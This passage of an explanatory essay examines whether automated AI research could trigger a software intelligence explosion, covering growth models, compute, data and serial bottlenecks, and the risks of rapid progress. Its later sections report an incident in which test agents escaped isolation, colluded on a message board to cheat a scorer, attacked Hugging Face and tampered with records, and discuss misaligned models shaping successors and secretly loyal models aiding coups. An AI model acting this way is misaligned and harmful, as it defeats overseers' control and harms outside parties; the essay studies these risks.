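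Growing compute also made researchers more productive, since they could run more experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate how much this matters with the same kind of formula that Cotra used for Anthropic, but they give compute two thirds of the weight. Holding compute fixed then cuts r to a third of its value, which brings all their estimates below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. The formula is a guess, though, and the true reduction could be larger or smaller. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace compute at four AI companies, and the answer depended on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

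Other errors would make the estimates of r too low. OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work, and academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. Counting academic research would lower the estimated growth of inputs and so raise the estimate of r. Most estimates also cover only pretraining, so they leave out gains from post-training and from better tools around the model.

The assumption that labour rises in proportion to software quality could also be too cautious. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, a smarter model adds more to research than its efficiency suggests.

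No one can calculate the net effect of these biases. Only the compute adjustment has a numerical estimate, and it is large enough on its own to reverse the conclusion. An r above 1 with compute held fixed is therefore a reasonable possibility, but the historical data don't establish it.

### What software quality should measure

The model treats A as one number, but AI software can improve in different ways. A developer might find a way to run an existing AI model on less compute, which is a gain in inference efficiency. The developer can then run proportionally more copies, so E = kA holds exactly. Or the developer might find a way to train an equally capable AI model on less compute and use the savings to train a more capable one. This provides better AI researchers, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, for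 which step 1 of the derivation is less certain.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) notes that models of this sort mostly describe AI workers becoming cheaper to run. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound on what could happen, since developers can also work on making the systems more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill raise a similar concern, arguing that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change very little.

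Measuring intelligence directly is also difficult, because whether AI progress is speeding up in percentage terms can depend on which scale a researcher picks. Chess programs have improved linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Neither scale is wrong, and Ord thinks general measures of AI ability have the same problem.

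A measure can go to infinity without anything very strange happening. If a system stops making mistakes, the average time it works between mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only rises to 100%. Ord observes that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas.

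### How many AI researchers a developer could run

Full automation would also make the initial research workforce larger. Chan and colleagues get their figure of millions of researchers by dividing the amount of text a developer's AI systems can produce in a day by the amount needed for one day of research. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers.

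The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. It assumes that running costs stay like today's, which may be optimistic if expert-level systems need to think for longer. It also counts all of OpenAI's inference compute, including what customers now use.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million. That figure covers only tasks that AI can already do, and it compares AI output with the number of tokens a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave a higher figure, reporting that the current expansion of AI computing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

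Putting 20 million researchers straight into the growth model gives absurd results. At a company with 2,000 human researchers, the workforce would grow 10,000-fold. Software quality would then start doubling every 30 seconds if λ is 1.40, or about every two hours if λ is 0.8. Many single experiments take longer than two hours. Ho and Whitfill stress that economists designed the model for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. The model doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, but some discoveries have to wait for others.

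A much smaller jump in labour would still matter, even in a loop that fades. In the example with λ at 0.8, about 18 times as much effective labour would make progress ten times as fast at the start. The nine doublings would then take just under eight months instead of 78. At today's steady pace they would take more than three years. An r below 1 means that each doubling takes longer than the one before, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of progress in months. So r = 1 isn't a line between danger and safety, although people sometimes treat it as one. Ord likewise warns that a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

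### The shape of an explosion and how it would end

If each doubling in the 17-month example kept taking 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real one, so it is more useful to ask what would stop the process, and when.

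Ord's answer begins with the generation time, his term for the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. The growth model treats improvement as continuous, as if AI systems benefited at every instant from what they had just discovered. In reality, improvement comes in steps, because a system has to find an improvement, put it into a successor and set the successor to work. If each round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so software quality can't become infinite in that time, however large the gains are.

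An infinite result needs infinitely many rounds in a limited time, so the rounds have to shorten quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. The gains per round don't need to grow for this to happen, and they can even shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast.

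*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a version of this for AI software, in which each generation of AI makes the next one quicker to train. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson don't suggest these time savings could continue forever, and he expects generation times to reach a floor. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting the software tools around it, are already very short, but they change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

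In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months. If every improvement required a new run of that length, only five runs would fit into the 17 months, and each would have to make the software about 3.5 times better to reach the same total improvement. Gains that large are possible, but assuming them is a much more specific claim than the smooth curve suggests.

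Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases:

1. Progress starts out exponential, at a pace that human researchers set.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter and the growth rate climbs.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Improvements run out, and progress levels off.

The growth model could be accurate in the second phase, but extending it into the third would be misleading, because the growth rate would stop rising while r still appeared to be above 1.

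The fourth phase is the reason r must eventually fall below 1. Software can get only so much out of a fixed set of chips, and as developers approach that limit, further improvements must become very hard to find. An explosion could also stop well short of that limit. Ord lists other possible limits, including the best that neural networks can do and a lack of training data on subjects people rarely write down.

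The distance to the ceiling matters as much as r does. If the first example reached its ceiling after four doublings instead of nine, those four would take about 12.5 months, compared with 18 at today's pace, and progress would peak at only three times today's speed. An r of 1.39 would then speed up one company's progress for about a year without causing an intelligence explosion.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran many simulations with different values for r, for the initial boost from automation and for the room left to improve. They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

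The estimate of how much room is left to improve is the weakest of these inputs. It is based partly on asking people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain and how large the gains might be. When a reader complained of false precision, one of the two researchers replied that these estimates are especially speculative and that a much wider range would be fair. A wider range would make both very large explosions and early fizzles more likely. The 60% and 20% figures are best read as the judgments of two informed people in 2025.

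Ord shows that even better data can't prove whether an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Any measurement covers a limited period, and slow growth in that period can speed up later, just as fast growth can slow down. Near the threshold, small differences in r lead to very different futures, and the estimates of r are far too rough to tell them apart. Ord suggests that developers report their generation times, which they can at least measure directly, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

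## Limits that could slow or stop the loop

The simplest form of the growth model leaves out compute and data. It also assumes that AI does every research task and that any amount of research can happen at once. Each of these simplifications could hide a bottleneck. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but a limit that doesn't matter when progress is twice as fast could matter when it is ten times as fast.

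### Too few computers for experiments

In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI systems doing research multiplies while the stock of chips stays roughly the same, so progress depends heavily on how well extra thinking can make up for the experiments there aren't enough chips to run.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough computers for 100 experiments a month, and AI gives it the equivalent of 1,000 researchers but no more computers. If the researchers can use the extra time to choose better ideas and design better tests, those 100 experiments may be worth several hundred of the old ones. Economists would then call labour and compute substitutes. But if every useful idea needs its own large experiment, the company still gets 100 results a month, and most of its new researchers wait for computers. Labour and compute are then complements, because adding more of one helps little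 without more of the other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ above 1, the loop accelerates under the usual condition, r above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers are added. The loop could then explode only if software improvements made later ones so much easier that even a constant human workforce would have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

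One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 2.58. It is based on the choices that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies responded by using much more of it per employee. If σ is 2.58, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to pay, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

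But frontier models also grew enormously, so an experiment that was close to the frontier in 2016 was tiny by 2024. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that replaces a company's raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. In this version, experiments became more expensive relative to pay, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

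The two versions disagree because they make different assumptions about how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, a fixed stock of chips needn't stop the loop, but if useful experiments have to grow with the frontier model, better software can't remove the bottleneck. A method that makes training twice as efficient halves the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets the company build a frontier model that is effectively twice as large. Near-frontier experiments then double in size too, so the company can run only as many of them as before.

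The data are too weak to settle which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute at every company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio was constant, but could badly distort the second version if it changed. The first version is also uncertain, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

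The strongest evidence that compute matters comes from Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. They found that better algorithms had made pretraining about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Much of the past progress may therefore have depended on growing compute. Even Forethought, a research organisation that takes a software explosion seriously, accepts that this dependence could very plausibly block one. If software progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, r would be half as large too. But researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because their companies were scaling up, and with a fixed stock of chips they would look for other methods.

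The main reply to the compute objection is that small experiments can stand in for large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and better prediction methods could plausibly follow. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier size were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and nobody has measured whether they do.

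Compute may grow too, because better AI brings in revenue to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model but expect it to run more slowly than the software loop. This loop also depends on local politics, since opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Running out of human examples

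Language models have learned mostly from what people have written. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that already outperforms them.

Forethought's article on data bottlenecks makes the objection more precise. The loop needs better data, though not ever more text, since software progress includes getting the same ability from less data. Much of what researchers count as better algorithms may really be better data. So far, developers have obtained better data largely from people, by filtering out bad text, turning existing software into practice tasks and paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models that its AI could learn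 from. Once AI surpasses the best experts, developers can no longer improve it by having it copy people.

An AI might also be worse at using its own inventions than at using ours, a problem Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". AI systems understand today's techniques well because they have read millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use them. If an AI invented a replacement for the transformer, no such material would exist, and today's systems need many examples to learn something properly. The AI would have to write a large and varied set of examples before its successors could master the new method.

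Reinforcement learning on checkable results reduces the need for human examples. It can take a model past human level, partly because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. AI research has many checkable results because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. AI can also help produce the practice tasks. At CSET's workshop on AI research automation, an employee of a frontier AI company described using AI to make about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

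The method works less well for skills that are hard to grade. Forethought notes that developers have plenty of code to train on but far fewer examples of good research judgement, and it thinks a lack of data could plausibly delay the automation of AI research. Feedback is also slower and more expensive in fields like biology. AI could therefore improve quickly at AI research and other work that is easy to check, but much less elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

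Forethought expects a narrow explosion to broaden later, once AI researchers find a learning method that needs far fewer examples. Learning methods transfer well to new tasks, even though trained models often don't. For example, the same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, but a model trained on chess is poor at Go. This is a reasonable argument about what such a method could do, but it doesn't show that AI researchers would find one.

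Forethought argues that data problems would slow every round by about the same proportion and so wouldn't stop the loop's acceleration. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months. If the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each is still faster than the last. But this holds only if the proportional slowdown stays roughly constant. If the improvements instead took 1.5, 2 and 2.7 times as long, each would take about 12 months and there would be no acceleration. Nobody has data from AI above human level to show which pattern to expect.

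### Work that stays at human speed

Even with enough chips and data, AI may be unable to do part of the research. A rule from computer science called Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole, as Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, explains for science in general:

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by how long it took before, and S is how many times faster AI does it. If AI makes 80% of the work instant, the other 20% still takes as long as before, so all the work together gets done at most five times faster.

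| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speedup if AI does it 10 times as fast | Overall speedup if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

As with the company whose AI wrote nearly all the code, making AI faster at tasks it already does soon stops helping much, and extending it to the remaining tasks helps far more.

The formula assumes that an abundance of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general ceiling on research capacity when AI labour is unlimited:

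ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now measures how well one research task can replace another. With α at 80%, the ceiling is five times human capacity when σ is 0, as before, and 25 times when σ is 0.5. For example, a company that can't automate the choice of experiments might partly compensate by having AI prepare each experiment much more carefully. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) similarly makes the gain depend on how many tasks AI does, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

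A ceiling doesn't necessarily make the process safe. At five times the normal speed, two years of progress would take less than five months.

The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. In Amdahl's formula, the maximum speedup doubles each time the human share halves, from 20% to 10% to 5%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this process across the whole economy. In the model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in this model if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years.

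This result counters the claim that any remaining human task must stop an explosion, but it doesn't establish that automation will spread fast enough to cause one. Because the model also includes hardware and economic growth, it gives weaker support for an explosion from software alone. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

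AI's uneven ability could also produce a temporary burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency. AI might quickly make it twice as fast, but its efficiency would then be 100% and could not double again. If AI is good mainly at this sort of optimisation, progress could speed up sharply and then slow as the components that are easy to improve approach their limits.

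### Whether research judgement is the scarce input

Some sceptics think the hard part of AI research is knowing what to work on. This judgement, which researchers call "taste", includes choosing a promising question, spotting when a surprising result matters and abandoning a bad idea early. If judgement limits progress, a million more agents to write code would add little, and might even slow research by filling scarce computers with poor experiments.

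Participants in a CSET workshop described two ways AI research could continue to depend on people. In one, AI automates coding and experiments but can't come up with whole new research programmes, so people still determine how fast research goes. In the other, which CSET calls the "expanding pie" model, AI takes over existing tasks and research might go very fast, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

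Some evidence supports this view. METR's interviews at Anthropic suggested that AI still mainly assists people. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study of four attempts at autonomous research. The study found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

But AI's judgement is improving too. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. That makes it hard to argue that AI will never develop good research taste. The sceptics can reasonably reply that picking the next step in a project is much easier than deciding which project deserves a year of work. Large decisions also produce less training data, because a company makes few of them and may wait months to find out whether they were right.

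### Steps that have to happen in order

Some research takes time no matter who does it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. Someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, and the next improvement may depend on the result.

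In the growth model, by contrast, adding enough researchers can speed up progress without limit. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible and adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In AI research, this ceiling has two main sources. The first is that training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations, where each step needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or new methods can shorten a single run. The second is that researchers must divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they learn.

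Better tools can raise the ceiling. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate on one project. The outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growth of the AI workforce, the ordinary growth model holds. If they fall somewhat behind, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they fall far enough behind, automation speeds up progress, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

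Copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and share their notes instantly, so replacing human researchers with AI might produce a large one-time increase in the maximum pace of research. But identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, and his argument mainly undermines forecasts of when that would happen. A developer could test for this limit now by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when adding more agents stops helping.

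The most obvious slow step is the large training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what happens if each new generation needs one. Its main argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that, without retraining, software quality has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles.
2. With retraining, the pace of the whole cycle doubles only if training runs also take half as long.
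3. A developer can halve the length of a run by using one doubling of training efficiency to finish sooner instead of to train a more capable model.
4. So the pace now doubles after six doublings instead of five. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer.

The delay from retraining is larger when progress would otherwise have accelerated steeply. In the growth model's 17-month example, the pace of progress doubles with about every 2.6 doublings of software quality. If retraining raises that to about 3.6, the nine doublings take about 21 months instead of 17, and progress at the end is about six times as fast as at the start instead of 11 times.

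Forethought also built a simple simulation in which software is improving about ten times as fast as today when full automation arrives. If the latest training run took 100 days, retraining lengthens a typical explosion from about 5 months to 16. If it took 30 days, the explosion lasts about 10 months. These delays are much longer than 20% because the simulation starts with long training runs, while the step-by-step argument assumes that developers have already been shortening them as progress sped up. Training times would therefore slow an explosion more after a sudden jump to full automation than after a gradual transition.

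Retraining is therefore more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it. This assumes that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs, which they may not be able to do if Trammell is right about chains of calculations. But the simulation may overstate the delay, because it leaves out post-training and more efficient ways to run an existing model.

### How near the loop is to sustaining itself

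Cunningham and colleagues try to combine several of these forces in one test. They ask whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI's own contribution is enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, and a loop that still includes people could in principle achieve it.

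Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index:

1. When software becomes three times as efficient, a model's score rises by about 7 points. This comes from the historical relationship between scores and training compute, and it assumes that better software has the same effect as more compute.
2. Software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. This suggests that when software becomes three times as efficient, research effort also has to triple just to keep the pace steady.
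3. The 7 points therefore have to make research about three times as productive. That works out at roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining. They also think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

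The conclusion depends heavily on the second step. Cunningham and colleagues also list a higher estimate of growth in software efficiency, tenfold a year instead of threefold, which counts every source of improvement. With that number, their formula gives a threshold of about 7% instead of 15%, which is below their estimate of the current gain. But research inputs may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

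The survey figure is also out of date. Anthropic's staff have since claimed a twelvefold productivity gain with the company's best internal model. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would exceed 15% per point if capability rose by fewer than eight points. But such claims probably overstate the benefit, and total research effort rises less than staff productivity because research also needs compute. The calculation helps identify what to measure, but it can't yet show whether a leading developer is above the threshold.

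### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Companies could help answer some of these questions by publishing how they divide their research spending, or by randomly giving some teams more compute and others more AI labour. CSET supports collecting more such evidence, but its workshop found that the results may not lead the two sides to agree.

The experts at the July 2025 workshop mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some important areas. Both camps could explain away evidence against their views. For example, AI models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted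 that the models would soon catch up.

Evidence of success can also be read both ways. If AI automates a larger share of research each year, one camp expects the loop to speed up the automation of the rest. The other camp thinks AI is doing the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress only means reaching the hard tasks sooner. The two camps expect much the same data until AI either takes over the remaining tasks or gets stuck on them, and by then there may be little time left to prepare.

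## Why very fast AI progress could be catastrophic

Fast AI progress becomes dangerous when laws, safety tests, medical defences and other safeguards fail to keep up with it. Defences might arrive too late, people might lose control of the research, or the group with the best AI might become too strong for anyone else to restrain. If AI progress and all these safeguards tripled in pace together, the world would go through much the same events in a third of the time, and would get benefits such as new medicines sooner.

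### Dangers that arrive before defences

The argument about timing runs as follows:

1. More capable AI will eventually make it possible to cause mass deaths, for example by designing a dangerous virus.
2. Governments and companies can build defences, but they need time after they see the danger coming.
3. Faster AI progress shortens that time.
4. It doesn't speed up the defences by as much.
5. So some dangers arrive before defences that would have been ready at a slower pace.

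Suppose warning signs appear 24 months before a dangerous model, and a countermeasure takes 18 months to prepare, which leaves 6 months to spare. If AI progress is three times as fast, the warning shrinks to 8 months and the countermeasure is 10 months late, unless people can prepare it at least 2.25 times as fast.

| Pace of AI progress (original pace = 1) | Warning time | An 18-month countermeasure is | Speedup the countermeasure needs |
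|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 6 months early | none |
| 1.33 | 18 months | just in time | none |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months late | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 8 months | 10 months late | 2.25 times |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 15.6 months late | 7.5 times |

In this invented example, the margin disappears well before the pace of progress doubles. A countermeasure that took only six months would still be ready in time at triple the pace, so the effect of speed depends on the size of the initial margin. The example also assumes that people act as soon as they see the signs. If they spend six months arguing about whether the signs are real, they use up a quarter of the warning time at the original pace but three quarters at triple the pace.

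Step 4 is the easiest to dispute, because defenders can use the same AI. How much it helps them varies a lot between fields.

Viruses are especially hard to defend against. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus then copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Suppose design takes 3 of the 18 months in the example, and trials, manufacture and delivery take the other 15. Even if AI makes design instant, the vaccine comes 7 months late at triple the pace.

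Other features of biology favour the attacker. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* says that the research organisation RAND identified five broad asymmetries between attack and defence in biology, four of which help attackers. The exception is access to resources, where defenders do better, according to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a post about the same analysis.

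Newer vaccines narrow the gap somewhat. War on the Rocks (2026) explains that a factory making mRNA vaccines can switch to a new disease by changing only the genetic sequence, so attackers can no longer count on having months before a vaccine exists. But an infection may go unnoticed for days or weeks while it incubates, and delivering the vaccine is still difficult. Defenders can gain more time by preparing before any warning. Stockpiled masks and spare vaccine factories help against many viruses, though somebody has to pay for them when no threat is in sight.

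Software is easier to defend at speed because a defender's AI can find a flaw, then write, test and release a repair without moving anything physical. Chan and colleagues therefore think attack and defence could keep pace with each other. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple mathematical models in which growing investment in finding software flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. The intuition is that attackers initially find plenty of flaws that defenders have missed, but defenders eventually repair most of the flaws there are.

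That result is encouraging about the long run, but attackers could do a great deal of damage before then. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more pessimistic. It notes that defenders have to protect everything while attackers need to succeed only once, and warns that new AI systems may widen the attackers' advantage. Software defences can in principle move as fast as the attacks, but only at organisations that install repairs quickly. A hospital that tests every update for a month stays exposed for that month, no matter how quickly an AI wrote the repair.

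### Losing oversight of the research

A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument about oversight concerns what happens when such a model does AI research:

1. As AI systems do more of the research, people see less of it and lose the expertise to judge it.
2. Nobody yet knows how to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems reliably.
3. A misaligned model that helps build its successor could pass on its aims, for example through the training data it writes or the tests it designs.
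4. When generations follow each other quickly, several can go by before anyone notices a problem.
5. So a developer could end up with an extremely capable model that has aims nobody chose and that nobody can correct.

Speed matters at step 4. If finding a hidden fault in a model takes three months and a new generation comes every six months, the developer can fix the fault before building the next model. If a new generation comes every month, the faulty model will have had three generations of successors by the time the fault is found, and the developer may be using the latest one to check for faults.

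In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson argued that progress could speed up most just as AI begins to surpass human researchers. New and extreme abilities would then appear just as people became unable to follow what the models do, which is when current alignment methods are most likely to fail.

Developers can stop when something looks wrong, and they can require a person to approve each important step, even though this slows progress. Davidson hoped they would, but he also saw why a cautious company might not. Companies can roughly track how much compute their rivals have, but they can't easily see how good their rivals' software is. A company that slows down therefore can't tell whether a less careful one is about to overtake it.

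In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using computer environments meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity.

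METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. No person had told them to do either. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

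The incident supports the claim that a developer can lose track of its own models. One OpenAI team had seen signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what those signs meant. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only on July 20. It also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. Developers can therefore pass bad behaviour from one model to another by accident, even if no model plans it.

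It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and neither report describes them trying to shape a future model or gain lasting power. Some agents refused to take part. The agents did try to tamper with records of their actions, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The task itself was hacking, and OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards. When OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software used with its public product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

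OpenAI also says that if its system for monitoring models' written reasoning had been running, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The outside investigators didn't check this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well safeguards work. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

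Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. So a leading developer will accept costly delays after a public failure. It is less clear whether it would do the same after an ambiguous sign that only its own staff had seen, like the one in May.

### Power without many helpers

Even a perfectly obedient AI could be dangerous if it obeyed too few people. The argument about power doesn't need any model to be misaligned:

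1. People who try to seize power today need the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and they face opponents about as capable as themselves.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of those helpers and outmatch those opponents.
3. An intelligence explosion could give one group such AI well before anyone else has it.
4. So that group could take power that nobody else would be able to check or take back.

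*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people inside companies and governments could use AI to seize power. At an AI company, a few executives might have a powerful model to themselves before its release. If AI had also replaced most of the staff, fewer people could object or warn the public. Someone could also train a model to secretly serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. If that model then helped to build its successors, the loyalty could spread to them.

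Within a state, the main check on power that AI could weaken is people's ability to refuse orders. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to obey and civil servants to keep the government running, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. AI systems doing those jobs might not refuse. This danger would grow slowly, because a government would first have to hand many of its functions over to AI. Chan and colleagues also mention a quicker route, in which people with secret access to a leading model use it to win over key decision-makers one by one.

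An intelligence explosion could turn one state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, perhaps first in cyberspace. Rivals who fear this might threaten or attack that state before it happens.

The objection that intelligence isn't the same as power is a good reply to the claim about states, but it has less force inside a country. A country with the best AI would still need factories to turn its designs into weapons, and it would still face other countries' existing armies. A head of government, however, already commands an army and would only have to stop depending on the consent of the people in it.

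Developers could also train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. That would help a great deal, as long as nobody at the company could secretly remove the restriction.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who tried to take over a country with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and would have few people to control it. The commenter adds that if the AI handed power back to the plotters, that would at least be a sign that alignment was working.

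### Safety research, the physical world and rivals

Three replies apply to more than one of these arguments. The most hopeful is that AI would also speed up safety research. As some evidence for this, Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. If safety work sped up as much as the rest of AI research, a faster pace might leave developers no worse prepared for each new model.

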